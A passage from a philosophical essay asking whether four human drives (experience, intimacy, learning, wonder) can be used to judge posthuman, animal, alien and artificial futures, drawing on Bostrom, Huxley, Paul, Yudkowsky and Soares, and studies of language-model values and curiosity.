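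The larger set of possible lives also includes many that are worse than any human life, and most ways of becoming posthuman might lead to those. Bostrom claims only that *some* posthuman lives would be very good, and he sets aside the drawbacks and risks of reaching them. A critic in *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), which also contains Bostrom's paper, objects that the transhumanist belief in diversity is perfectly consistent with human extinction. The comparison with the valley is also incomplete, because the sage returns with the same idea of good land as everyone else, while an explorer with an altered mind might not.

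The first step is open to doubt because a moment can feel better than it is. In 1882, William James described breathing nitrous oxide. He felt that he was seeing deep truths and wrote them down, but he admitted that the notes would look like meaningless drivel to a sober reader. He felt he had learned something when he hadn't, much like someone in Nozick's experience machine. Other moments may be so good partly because they are rare. A woman who finishes her first marathon is happy for reasons that would no longer apply if she could finish one every morning without effort.

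A sample is informative only about more of the same kind of thing, but the future self in Bostrom's letter writes, "What I have is not more of what you have." If so, a good evening on a terrace is very little evidence of what his life is like. The extrapolation works only if some continuity with human life remains.

We can probably extrapolate some drives further than others. Learning extends easily, because there will always be more to find out, and a person who understands one proof can imagine understanding a harder one. New senses could give people new experiences, though nobody can say in advance what echolocation would feel like to them. Wonder depends on meeting something vast or beyond understanding, so a mind that had read every library "in the blink of an eye", as Bostrom's future self has, would need bigger mysteries than ours. Intimacy may extend least. A mind with much more attention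 might know a thousand people as well as we know our closest friends, but each of them would have to share that mind's friendship with all the others.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks concrete utopias, which describe particular people enjoying particular things, are too small and familiar. The same objection applies to the harder future, with its geology courses, shared dinners and cheap trains. Readers may prefer it mainly because it resembles a good week in their own lives. But a vaguer utopia such as Bostrom's gives them even less to judge, because they can't tell whether they would love the unnamed games and feelings in his letter or find them empty.

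Extrapolation gives much better support to the modest conclusion that more of life could be like its best parts. We know people can have such moments because some already do. Bostrom himself points out that some people alive today enjoy levels of well-being that most of us can hardly hope for. Bringing ordinary days closer to those levels wouldn't require anyone to develop new drives.

Bostrom's evidence about longer lives is also better than his evidence about altered minds. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent of people wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent later said it would be worth reaching that age even if they had to exercise, avoid alcohol and watch their diet. He infers that people answer hypothetical questions about long life carelessly, and that old people are better judges. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any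 of their remaining time in exchange for better health. This suggests that people still want to live at ages that younger people consider not worth reaching.

For cognition, he offers only personal observation. He thinks gifted musicians are at least as eager to improve as other people, so gains in ability seem to stay worth having as ability rises. He acknowledges that the gifted may have become so good because they were already unusually eager. Even if he is right about musicians, they want to get better at something they already love, so their eagerness is not evidence about people who have come to love different things.

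### Losing the ability to judge

Hoel argues that we should stay human partly because the less future beings resemble us, the less sure we can be about what would be good or bad for them, until our ethics no longer applies. A mind that spanned a planet might regard the death of one individual within it as "not even a sneeze". Hoel compares such beings to Wittgenstein's lion, which we couldn't understand even if it talked.

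Hoel proposes the Shakespeare Test to tell whether a future is still recognisable. It asks whether aspects of Shakespeare's work still appear in the civilisation's life, and whether its people can still appreciate the plays. Hoel thinks two ways of altering people would fail. In the first, parents would edit their children's genes. Altruism disadvantages the child who has it and mostly benefits others, so parents would choose intelligence over empathy and athleticism over bravery. Their gifted, arrogant children would see Shakespeare as just another Neanderthal. In the second, people would link their brains until billions of separate minds became one. Hoel also rejects a future full of machines without consciousness, though those machines would not be altered humans.

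He calls all of these futures horrors, which doesn't fit well with his claim that we can't judge inhuman futures. If our ethics doesn't apply to a merged mind, we can't use it to condemn one. His argument works better against the transition than against the result, because the billions of people who would lose their separate lives in the merger are ordinary humans, and we can judge what it would do to them.

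The test is also too lenient toward familiar evils. Hoel admits that his preferred future would probably contain racism and religious wars, and perhaps another holocaust, because it would be like the past. Suppose people became unable to feel murderous jealousy. They might watch *Othello* and fail to understand how a missing handkerchief could help drive a man to kill his wife. They would do worse on the test, even though jealousy would no longer lead anyone to murder.

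In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory of value to answer the worry about recognition. We may be unable to imagine some things that we would want to want if we could imagine them fully. A man who has never heard a fugue may already be disposed to love one. On this view, posthumans could enjoy things that are beyond our present capacities but that we are already disposed to value, so we needn't adopt alien values to have a reason to seek them.

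The answer works only if enhancement reveals dispositions that people already have rather than installing new ones, and the two can look alike from the outside. Bostrom compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. But an eight-year-old doesn't already have an adult's romantic desires that she would notice if she were more intelligent. Puberty changes what she wants. Most people still think it is good for her to grow up, so the comparison shows that a change in drives can be good, but not that we are already disposed to value posthuman pleasures.

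### Whether human nature sets a limit

Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, accepts that posthumans might live well by their own standards but denies that this gives us a reason to become posthuman. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, sets out and criticises his view. Agar supports moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or near the present human range. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect or Usain Bolt's speed. He argues from what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences that have no value for members of another. He concludes that humans should judge enhancements by human values.

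Bostrom considers a similar objection, that it wouldn't be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron. He replies that people's interests, unlike a plant's, depend partly on what they care about. A farmer should look after her crops while she farms, but this is no reason for her to remain a farmer. Likewise, people have reason to sleep only because they need it, and someone who could do without sleep would lose nothing by giving it up.

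Unlike our interest in sleep, some interests give us a reason to protect them even if we wouldn't miss them once they were gone. A mother who loves her son, for example, has a reason to refuse a drug that would end her love. Bostrom grants that individuals can have such interests, which he calls categorical. His example is a Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to become posthuman. But Bostrom doubts that all humans share a categorical interest that would rule out becoming posthuman.

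The four drives are reasonable candidates for shared categorical interests, although they rule out only some ways of becoming posthuman. Most people with friends would refuse to become someone who wanted no friends, and many curious people would feel the same about their curiosity. Comfort seems partly different. If people's bodies were changed so that they no longer felt the cold, few would miss wanting a warm house. This gives the selection premise some of the support it needed for leaving comfort off the list, but not all of it, because people also enjoy hot baths and would probably want to keep that enjoyment. People can also be unwilling to lose drives that are not on the list, as a proud aristocrat would be with his love of ruling.

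Blackford doubts that Agar can identify a rich set of values that all humans share. People everywhere value security and their own kin, but beyond a minimum, their values differ a good deal between and within societies. Human values may also include dissatisfaction with human limits. People in many societies have wanted to live longer and to be stronger or cleverer, so an appeal to human values could support radical enhancement. Agar accepts that people want these things, but worries that getting them would mean losing other things they value. For example, he thinks a potential lifespan of many centuries might make people more afraid of death and loosen their ties to those they love. Anyone who judges by the four drives can take this worry about losing intimacy seriously without accepting species relativism.

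Allen Buchanan, in *Human nature and enhancement*, rejects the idea that human nature sets a limit. He argues that it contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and sees no reason to think that removing some of the bad would endanger too much of the good. Fukuyama thinks the good and bad are harder to separate. In a 2004 article, he wrote that people who never felt jealous would never feel love, and that people without feelings of exclusivity wouldn't be loyal to those close to them.

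Choi and Bowles's simulation gives Fukuyama some support, because kindness within the group and hostility to outsiders spread together. But the simulation also included tolerant altruists, who were rare only because groups of hostile altruists defeated them in war. An engineer could make tolerant altruists more common without relying on natural selection, although they might still need protection from hostile neighbours.

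In *Is there a role for ‘human nature’ in debates about human enhancement?*, Groll and Lott dispute one step in arguments like Buchanan's. People often argue that because human nature includes both good and bad traits, the fact that a trait is part of our nature implies nothing about what is good. Groll and Lott call this conclusion the Inert View and think it is wrong. Foot's theory suggests a way to reject it, because she holds that a creature's kind helps determine what a good life for it would be. A trait could then matter because of its place in human life, even if jealousy and spite are also human. This leaves open whether people could do well as a different kind of creature.

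Buchanan also has a reply to Hoel. He argues that since we can already criticise human nature, we must have some conception of the good that doesn't simply copy it, so we needn't lose the ability to judge when our nature changes. As Blackford notes, Buchanan doesn't say where this conception comes from. If it comes partly from our drives, people with altered drives could still judge, but might judge differently.

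### The circle in *Brave New World*

If a technology alters people's drives, the result may be bad when judged by the old drives and good when judged by the new ones. A standard that consists of human drives can't settle this conflict until someone chooses whose drives to use, and using either set to make that choice favours that set.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is the best-known example. In its World State, technicians grow embryos in bottles and stunt some of them to produce a class of contented labourers. Recordings teach children their opinions while they sleep. Adults have plenty of sex and entertainment, and they take a drug called soma for any sadness that remains. Hoel calls this society a dystopia despite its happiness, because its people lack human relationships and human ways of living. Its inhabitants would disagree, but most readers seem to share Hoel's view.

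| Practice in the World State | Judged by the four drives | Judged by the inhabitants' drives |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses use alarms and electric shocks to make infants fear books and flowers | Destroys the drive toward learning and one source of wonder | Makes better workers, who don't miss either |
| Nobody has parents, and lasting love is improper | Removes intimacy | Prevents jealousy and grief |
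| The government suppresses new science | Ends most learning | Protects a stable society |
| People take soma when they feel unhappy | Replaces experience of the world with a pleasant feeling | Provides a holiday from trouble |

The World State in *Brave New World* satisfies none of our drives, but it does well by the standard of its inhabitants' drives, which also makes our families look unhealthy and obscene.

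The inhabitants' approval is almost worthless as evidence that their society is good. Conditioning succeeds with nearly all of them, so they would approve with a probability of perhaps 0.99 whether or not it was good, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Our disapproval has a similar weakness, because people with our drives would dislike a world without families whether or not its inhabitants were living well. Counting votes can't settle whether the society is good, even if a government could create as many contented voters as it liked.

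Mill would ask people who had known both ways of life which they preferred. Huxley's novel has two such characters. Linda grows up in the World State and is stranded for years on a reservation where people still have families. She longs to go home, and when she returns, she takes soma until she dies. Her son John grows up on the reservation, reading Shakespeare, and finds the World State unbearable. Each prefers the society they grew up in. Huxley invented both characters, so their choices aren't evidence about real people, but they illustrate why someone who has lived in two societies may not be an impartial judge of them.

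The rule taken from Kitcher, which rejects futures where some people override the wishes of others, solves only part of the problem. It rules out what happens to Huxley's infants, who crawl eagerly toward the books and flowers before the nurses shock them. The nurses are overriding what the infants want. But a more advanced World State could design embryos that would never be curious. That would override no one's wishes, because the technicians would have prevented the wish for books and flowers from forming. The rule is therefore better at protecting existing people from having their drives changed than at protecting their descendants from being designed without those drives.

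The circle also raises a different problem for each of the three roles the drives might play. If the drives are the source of what is good, then learning is good for us but not for Huxley's labourers, and neither side is mistaken, so the drives can't settle which kind of person to create. If the drives are evidence of what is good, then conditioning has made the labourers' drives unreliable and learning may be as good as ever, but an inhabitant of Huxley's world could say that our drives are the unreliable ones. If the drives are only a shared starting point, the agreement includes the people now arguing but not their descendants with altered drives, who have had no chance to object.

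Perhaps people should judge by the drives they have now. Blackford finds it plausible that we have no alternative, since he sees no objective values with authority over us, and the values we expect to have later aren't yet ours. But this rule would have misled earlier humans. If the hypothesis about domineering males is right, our ancestors changed greatly in temperament, and the males who lost their power would have called the change a disaster. We approve of it, as expected, because we judge it by the drives it helped produce.

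Judging by future drives is worse, because any change that made people content with the result would pass. Under that standard, a government could justify slavery by breeding slaves who enjoyed it.

A third possibility is to count only the judgements that both sets of drives support. Huxley's labourers and his readers would both object to a painful disease, so a future that spread one would fail this standard. But the World State's treatment of learning would pass, since only the readers object to it. The shared judgements are mostly about health and safety, so a standard limited to them would no longer be based on the four drives.

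### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes the same problem for one person making a decision. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it. They say their new life has a meaning you can't understand until you try it. But they are vampires now, so you would expect them to enjoy it.

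Paul distinguishes two kinds of transformative experience. An epistemically transformative one teaches someone something they could not learn any other way, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. A personally transformative one changes what they care about most. Becoming a vampire would do both, and Paul thinks having a first child often does too. The ordinary way to make a hard decision is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Before a transformative experience, you don't know what value to assign to it, and the value could depend on whether you use your present preferences or the ones you will acquire.

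Paul proposes choosing based partly on whether you want to discover what the new life would be like, including who you would become. The decision can then be rational without a forecast of happiness. However, wanting to discover a new life is very close to the drives toward experience and learning, so curious people would have a reason to accept many changes, perhaps even one that would end their curiosity. Paul's approach describes how such a person could choose sensibly, but it doesn't show that the result would be good.

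Blackford thinks we usually manage transformative choices because our values already include some openness to change. People who move abroad or switch careers expect their tastes to change and don't mind. They can also ask others who have made the same choice and still share most of their outlook. Nobody can do that before the first radical enhancement, so he recommends small steps, even for people who hope for a posthuman future.

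Bostrom also gives conditions for a careful transition. Among other things, the change must be gradual, and the person must freely choose each step, gain new capacities without losing old ones, and keep many of their memories, desires and relationships. He means these conditions to preserve a person's identity, but they also help to protect the drives, and they would rule out what the nurses do in *Brave New World*.

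Gradual change and free choice are not enough by themselves. In the comfortable future, nobody forced the schools to close, and each generation may have found its own small loss of curiosity acceptable. But if every generation loses 5 per cent of the curiosity its parents had, only about 36 per cent remains after twenty generations (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The earlier steps have already changed the people who approve each new one. Bostrom's condition about keeping old capacities would reveal the decline if someone compared the twentieth generation with the first.

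Forecasts could make that comparison possible before the damage happens. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher argues that researchers can study future values systematically, by mapping the values people might come to hold and asking which technologies would lead them to those values. In 2023 he and Henrik Skaug Sætra described several ways technology changes moral beliefs. It can give people new options or make existing ones easier, alter what they expect from one another, and change how they see a situation. An AI companion that needs nothing, for example, might lead people to see a friend with needs as a burden.

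These methods can suggest what might change, though probably not precisely when or by how much. A forecast that our grandchildren will care less about friendship is a useful warning while there are still people who would object. Expecting them to be happy with the change is not a reason to allow it, since the technicians in Huxley's *Brave New World* could have confidently predicted the same of the people they conditioned.

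The best evidence on whether a change to human drives is an improvement would come from people who can switch between the old state and the new one. In 1609, Galileo showed Venetian officials distant ships through his telescope, and a couple of hours later they could see the same ships without it. They could trust the telescope because what it showed matched what they saw with their own eyes. Someone whose drives had changed could similarly return to their old state and say whether they still recommended the new one. People with cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear, can already switch the device off and compare, so their opinion of it is worth more than that of someone who could not go back.

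This check can fail, for instance if the person remembers only that the altered state felt wonderful, as James remembered his visions. It also works only for changes a person can reverse. That rules out permanent changes, as well as the case of a child designed without a drive, who has no earlier state to return to. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that humanity might split, with some people remaining human and others altering themselves. The unaltered people could report what the others had stopped caring about. But Blackford warns that two such populations might lose their spontaneous empathy for each other, which would leave neither with much reason to listen to the other.

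## Minds that do not share human drives

Animals, aliens and artificial minds may never have had human drives, so they are a harder test of the transfer premise than altered humans are. Writers on the subject often conflate the prediction that such minds will lack the four drives with the judgement that the drives are therefore the wrong measure of value for them. Evidence can support or undermine the prediction, but the value judgement needs its own argument.

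Animals show that a mind can have some of the four drives without the others. An octopus will investigate a jar, but it usually lives alone. Sheep strongly want company and show little interest in puzzles. An intelligent alien might have any combination of the drives, or none.

### Getting information without curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI would probably kill everyone, make a detailed case for the first claim in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a mind could go by the value of information instead of curiosity, investigating only when the likely use justified the time and resources. They are responding to the view that a very intelligent machine would surely have curiosity or give it to itself, because any mind has to investigate new things to act well and animals probably evolved curiosity for this reason.

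Suppose a machine wants only titanium and has time to dig in only one place. A known seam holds 10 tonnes. A patch of oddly coloured ground has a 0.2 probability of holding 30 tonnes and otherwise holds nothing, so it yields 6 tonnes on average. Without a survey, the machine should dig at the seam. If it can survey the patch first, it will dig there when the survey finds titanium and at the seam when it doesn't, and get 14 tonnes on average (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10). The survey is worth the difference, 4 tonnes, so the machine should do it if it uses up less titanium than that. If the patch could hold at most 9 tonnes, the survey would be worth nothing to the machine, because no result would change where it dug, though a curious child might still want to know why the ground was an odd colour.

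Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could make time for idle investigation without enjoying it, even if it couldn't calculate the benefit of unexpected discoveries in advance. It could notice how often such investigation has been useful in the past and set aside some time for it. They think such a mind might do better than people, whose curiosity is much older than science. Students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, for example, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

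They treat boredom in the same way. Bored people try new things and sometimes find something better. A mind without boredom can get this benefit by weighing exploring, which means trying untested options, against exploiting, which means using the best option found so far. Exploring is worthwhile only while there is enough time left to use what the mind learns. Suppose one lever gives 5 points on every pull, while an untried lever either gives 10 on every pull, with probability 0.2, or always gives nothing. An agent that pulls the new lever once and then stays with whichever is better would score a total of 14 points on average over three pulls, compared with 15 from the familiar lever. Over ten pulls it would score 56, compared with 50.

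Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that is far more intelligent than any human, controls a billion galaxies, and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found and eat only that until the end of time. The machine would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care, and it would be making no mistake given what it wants.

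Telling a mind without human drives how pleasant curiosity feels wouldn't persuade it to become curious. A machine that wants only titanium cubes could foresee being glad of the change afterwards, but it would refuse because it could also foresee fewer cubes. For the same kind of reason, people would refuse a pill that made them love titanium cubes, even though they would beg not to be changed back once they had taken it.

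The argument shows that a mind *could* investigate well without curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence probably would, because calculation is more efficient, and that even a machine that began with curiosity might replace it with calculation. This prediction is less secure, because it depends on the machine being able to do the calculation. The titanium machine had all the relevant probabilities, but a mind in an unfamiliar world would have to guess them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI systems may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, but they expect the resulting drives to differ from ours.

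### Pressures toward similar drives

Engineers who build learning machines have faced this difficulty for decades, and one of their solutions resembles a drive. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how it developed. Early designs rewarded a program for encountering things it had failed to predict. Such a program can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Later designs rewarded the program for reducing its errors. If its error on the static stays at 10, it receives no reward, but if its error in a maze falls from 10 to 6, it receives a reward of 4, which encourages it to keep exploring the maze.

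The infants behaved in much the same way as the program, watching longest when events were neither too predictable nor too surprising. Babies and programs may need similar habits because both have to learn in a world that mixes patterns with noise, and an alien would too. But the program's reward is only a number that changes what the program does next, and nothing in the design requires the program to enjoy it.

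Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that the benefits of trust and cooperation depend on very general facts about agents and groups, not on details specific to humans. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data will learn to drive safely in more situations than cars that use their data to compete with one another. Railton also suggests that people may acquire much of their ethical competence from a few starting dispositions, such as curiosity and a readiness to trust others until given a reason not to. If so, other social learners might acquire similar competence.

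However, Railton doesn't think living by shared rules requires feelings. He compares artificial agents to governments, companies and universities, which have goals and keep agreements although they have no emotions or unified consciousness. The pressure toward cooperation therefore favours reliable partners, but it need not produce a drive toward intimacy, which is a drive to be close to someone. No comparable pressure toward wonder is known, which is unsurprising because researchers still disagree about what function wonder served in humans.

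### Where competition could lead

Competition could also eliminate the drives. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom questions the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has produced beings who love and play, and he describes two ways it might not.

In one scenario, people run their minds on computers and find it efficient to replace parts of them with standard modules bought from specialists. A person might start with a module for arithmetic and keep replacing parts until the whole system worked superbly but was no longer conscious. In the other scenario, play, friendship, art and humour stop being useful. Bostrom suggests that some of these activities evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake, since only a healthy and clever person can dance well or be funny. Future minds might prove their quality with less effort, for instance by letting others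 inspect them, and minds that never stopped working would then outcompete the rest.

Even a small advantage would be enough over a long period. If two populations start out equal and the one that never plays grows by 1 per cent a year relative to the other, it will be about 145 times as large after 500 years (1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145).

Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities and thinks a single worldwide authority might prevent them by controlling the competition. But because they are possible, history is a poor guarantee against them. Even if Amodei is right that people's better intuitions have tended to build on one another, this happened when all the competitors were humans, who needed sleep and company.

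The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about competition in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). He thinks it would continue even in a very rich future, because resources would still be finite and any lineage that kept copying itself would eventually use them up. But evolution often rewards cooperation. The choice of mates might favour artistic taste or benevolence, and competition between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. Schwitzgebel also discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might not be conscious, because it would find everything too easy to need conscious effort. He replies that rivals of equal ability would keep things difficult.

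Schwitzgebel also lists obedience among the traits that group competition might favour, and obedience could easily displace curiosity. Neither he nor Bostrom can say which traits would win, since that would depend on the resources each trait requires and what it achieves among minds that don't exist yet. The first claim is plausible for many possible minds, but nobody has shown that it holds for most of them.

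### What AI systems show so far

Present AI systems could acquire human dispositions more directly, because they learn from human writing. They seem to acquire at least the way people express curiosity, though not equally from all cultures. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared how language models express curiosity with how people in many countries expressed it in questions on Yahoo! Answers. The models flattened the differences between cultures and came closest to the way people in Western countries express curiosity. Further training narrowed the gap between models and people by up to half.

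*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined what Anthropic's Claude models seem to value when people use them. It covered 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 in which the models had to do more than state facts. The researchers counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide a response, and found 3,307 of them. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Intellectual curiosity was on the list, but the ten most common values did not include it or anything like intimacy or wonder.

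These values suit the models' job. A recording of a good pharmacist at work would probably also show a lot of helpfulness and little wonder, even if the pharmacist often felt wonder outside work. The values also depended on the user. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues used Claude models to identify the values, which may have biased the results, and they don't claim to show what the models are like inside.

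In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose to learn when nobody tells them what to learn. For 144 rounds, players freely chose among six potions and tried to work out which ingredients made the one they picked, and in which order. The 175 university students who played received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, but they gradually explored and learned to make various potions, and different people chose differently. Five language models played 50 times each. Most either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model varied little. Asking some of the models to reason step by step made only a limited difference.

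The human result provides some of the missing evidence for curiosity in adults, though only in students. The models' behaviour is harder to interpret. If a model treated the task as succeeding as often as possible, repeating a recipe that worked was the right strategy, just as it is right for the cheesecake machine to stop experimenting. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may behave differently.

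Amayuelas and colleagues think current agents based on language models aren't curious because of how they work. On their definition, a curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improves those predictions with experience, chooses actions for what it can learn from them, and keeps what it has learned for later. Current agents try many things, but the underlying language model usually stays the same however surprising the results are. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model might do some of this learning within a single conversation.

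None of this evidence settles whether any AI system *feels* curiosity. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) classifies the questions that language models ask people, and states that it measures curiosity as expressed in conversation. A model trained on human writing will probably produce curious-sounding questions whether or not it feels anything, so those questions are almost no evidence either way. Failing to explore in a potion game is equally poor evidence that a system feels nothing, since a person with feelings may also keep brewing the same potion. The definition used by Amayuelas and colleagues doesn't help either, because it concerns how a system computes. Even less is known about wonder, which these studies didn't set out to measure.

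### From missing drives to a wrong measure

Even if most possible minds lack the four drives, it doesn't follow that friendship and learning are worthless, or that they matter only to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares don't draw that conclusion. They expect that machines with very different goals wouldn't preserve anything like a sense of humour, and they call its loss tragic. The cheesecake machine could be defective even though it doesn't consider itself so.

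The conclusion needs a further premise, such as the claim that something is good for a being only if that being is drawn to it. A desire theorist accepts this premise and so must say that learning does not benefit a machine that would never want it, though it still benefits people who do. Someone who thinks knowledge is good for any mind able to have it rejects the premise, and can say that the machine is missing something without knowing it.

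If the drives are evidence of what is good, the significance of a mind that lacks them depends on why it lacks them. When someone born without a sense of smell notices no gas, that isn't evidence that there is no leak. Similarly, an alien that has never been able to form a friendship tells us little about whether friendship is good. It would be stronger evidence against friendship if a thousand alien civilisations had all had close friends, understood what they were giving up, and abandoned friendship without regret. Agreement among minds can be just as uninformative as an alien's inability to form friendships. If every intelligent species were curious, that might be only because curiosity is useful, and Street's argument would apply to all of them.

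If the drives are only a shared starting point, an agreement based on them can still guide the people who made it, even though a mind without the drives isn't a party to it.

### Where the drives misjudge animals

The transfer premise can still be false because the standard gives wrong answers about beings whose lives plainly can go well or badly. Animals are the best test because, unlike aliens, they have been studied.

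Many laying hens break their breastbones, and a hen kept in a bare cage can't build a nest or bathe in dust. Hens care about these things. One that is about to lay will push hard against a weighted door to reach a nest. If breeders developed hens with stronger bones, and farmers gave every hen a nest and some dry earth, billions of birds would live much better lives. Judged by the four drives, only a little of this improvement would count, perhaps the dust bath as a new bodily experience. The hens wouldn't learn much more or become closer to one another, and the standard doesn't include freedom from pain.

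Human drives are a worse standard for golden hamsters, which live alone as adults. Two adults in one cage often fight and sometimes kill each other, so closeness is not good for every creature. New experiences can also be unwelcome. Wild rats may avoid an unfamiliar object for days, so repeatedly changing their surroundings to enrich their lives might only frighten them.

A defender could restrict the standard to beings that have the four drives. That seems sensible, but it gives up the transfer premise. The restricted standard also could not judge the whole of a future that contains animals, as nearly every future people discuss does.

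### Living badly or only differently

The animal cases are fairly easy to judge because they involve pain and fighting, but a contented mind is harder. An intelligent creature might live in an ocean under the ice of a distant moon, never having met another. It enjoys drifting in the warm currents and has never cared to work out what moves them, though it could. Judged by the four drives, its life contains some experience but almost no intimacy, learning or wonder.

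One answer is to judge each being by a standard that fits its kind. The anthology *Philosophy Through Science Fiction Stories* describes the human version of this view, in which the good consists of flourishing in distinctively human capacities, such as creativity, intellect, appreciation of beauty and loving relationships. By the same reasoning, the standard for a hamster's life would not include company, while the standard for a hen's would include a nest. This resembles how Foot judges living things and why Agar judges human enhancement by human values. On this view, the creature under the ice would quite possibly live well, though differently from us.

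A standard based on kinds requires each being to belong to a kind with a characteristic way of life. If a creature is the only one of its kind and whatever it does counts as characteristic, it can't live badly. Artificial minds make this problem more practical. A company could design a conscious program to enjoy being insulted, and the program would then flourish by being insulted. The standard also makes it hard to decide whether it would be better to fill a galaxy with people or with cheesecake eaters, since each might do well by the standard of its own kind.

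Another answer treats awareness, the widest item on the related list, as valuable in any being that has it, so it covers hens, aliens and machines without anyone having to identify their kinds. If the cheesecake machine isn't aware of anything, its billion galaxies contain no life that goes well or badly. But awareness alone can't be what makes a life go well, because an animal in constant pain is fully aware of it. If only pleasant awareness counts, the view becomes hedonism, which approves of both the comfortable future and a cheesecake machine that enjoys its cheesecake.

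It seems better to decide which beings count by whether they are aware, and to decide what is good for each one partly by its own nature. On this view, a rock or an unconscious machine cannot be badly off, but a hen can be, in ways unrelated to friendship or wonder. The creature under the ice counts, and nothing so far shows that its life is bad.

If so, people in the comfortable future may still be missing something, even though they are contented too. Their infants presumably still stare at a ball that seems to pass through a wall. They are born with a drive to learn and grow up in a place where they have no use for it. The creature may have no such drive. Lewis's test, which asks what someone would want to want after imagining it fully, helps to distinguish the cases. If somebody explained the currents and the creature became fascinated, it would be reasonable to conclude that it had been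 missing something. If it understood the explanation completely and went back to drifting, it would be hard to say what it lacked.

The test is much less useful for an artificial mind, because whoever builds the mind can also decide how it will respond to the explanation. A mind built to be indifferent to learning might have nothing to regret, even though its builders could have made one that loved to learn. People might prefer a future with the second mind even if neither would live badly. That preference would be about what sort of world is worth making, which is a separate question from what is good for either mind.

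## Ranking whole futures by several drives

The ranking premise is that futures can be compared by how far they fulfil the drives. It could be false even if the first four premises are true, because a future can fulfil one drive well and another badly. To illustrate, three futures could each be scored from 0 to 10 on every drive.

| Future | Experience | Intimacy | Learning | Wonder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
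| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

People in future A travel widely, have close friends and understand almost everything, so hardly anything astonishes them. Life in future B is good on all four drives but outstanding on none. People in future C spend years alone exploring strange places, and few of them know anyone well. Each future beats each of the others on at least one drive, so ranking them requires a rule for combining the scores.

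| Rule | A | B | C | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 31 | 28 | 30 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 1,000 | 2,401 | 2,187 | B |
| Add the scores, counting wonder twice | 32 | 35 | 39 | C |

Each future wins under one of the rules, although the scores never change.

### What the rules assume

Anyone who adds the scores assumes that a gain on one drive makes up for an equal loss on another, so that a point of wonder is worth as much as a point of intimacy. Nobody has a common unit for comparing them, and small changes to the weights can change the winner. C overtakes A if wonder counts for more than 1.125 times as much as each of the other drives. B can also win, but only if intimacy and wonder each get more than a third of the total weight.

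The weights could come from surveys. People in most countries rank benevolence at or near the top of their values, which might justify counting intimacy twice. A would then score 41, B 35 and C 33. But these weights would depend on what people now say they value, and a government could change their answers by conditioning them.

Multiplying suits goods that are worth little without one another. Raising wonder in A from 1 to 2 would double the product, while raising it in C from 9 to 10 would increase it by only a ninth. Multiplying also doesn't require a common unit. If wonder were scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, all three products would be ten times as large and their order would stay the same.

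Multiplying the scores does require a true zero, a score that means none at all. Weight has one, so four kilograms is twice two kilograms. Temperature in Celsius doesn't, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. If the scale for every drive ran from 2 to 12 instead of 0 to 10, each score would rise by 2. The products would become 5,184, 6,561 and 6,655, and C would beat B, though the order of the sums wouldn't change. We know roughly what it means to have no friends, but a complete lack of experience or wonder is much harder to define. We would also still have to choose weights, since multiplying by the score for wonder twice puts C first again.

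Perhaps no rule is correct, because some good futures can't be ranked against each other. If someone can't choose between A and B because they consider them equally good, a slight improvement to A, such as raising wonder from 1 to 2, should make them prefer A. If they still can't choose, they probably didn't consider the two exactly equal. Adding and multiplying can't represent this, because both rules always produce a winner or an exact tie.

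### How the drives conflict

These problems would matter little if a future that satisfied one of the four drives better always satisfied the other three better too. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives one reason why it might not. Transhumanists mostly imagine happier, cleverer and longer-lived individuals, but most people say that relationships give their lives meaning. Some older utopias, such as Aldous Huxley's *Island* and B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two*, reorganise society but largely neglect what technology could do for people.

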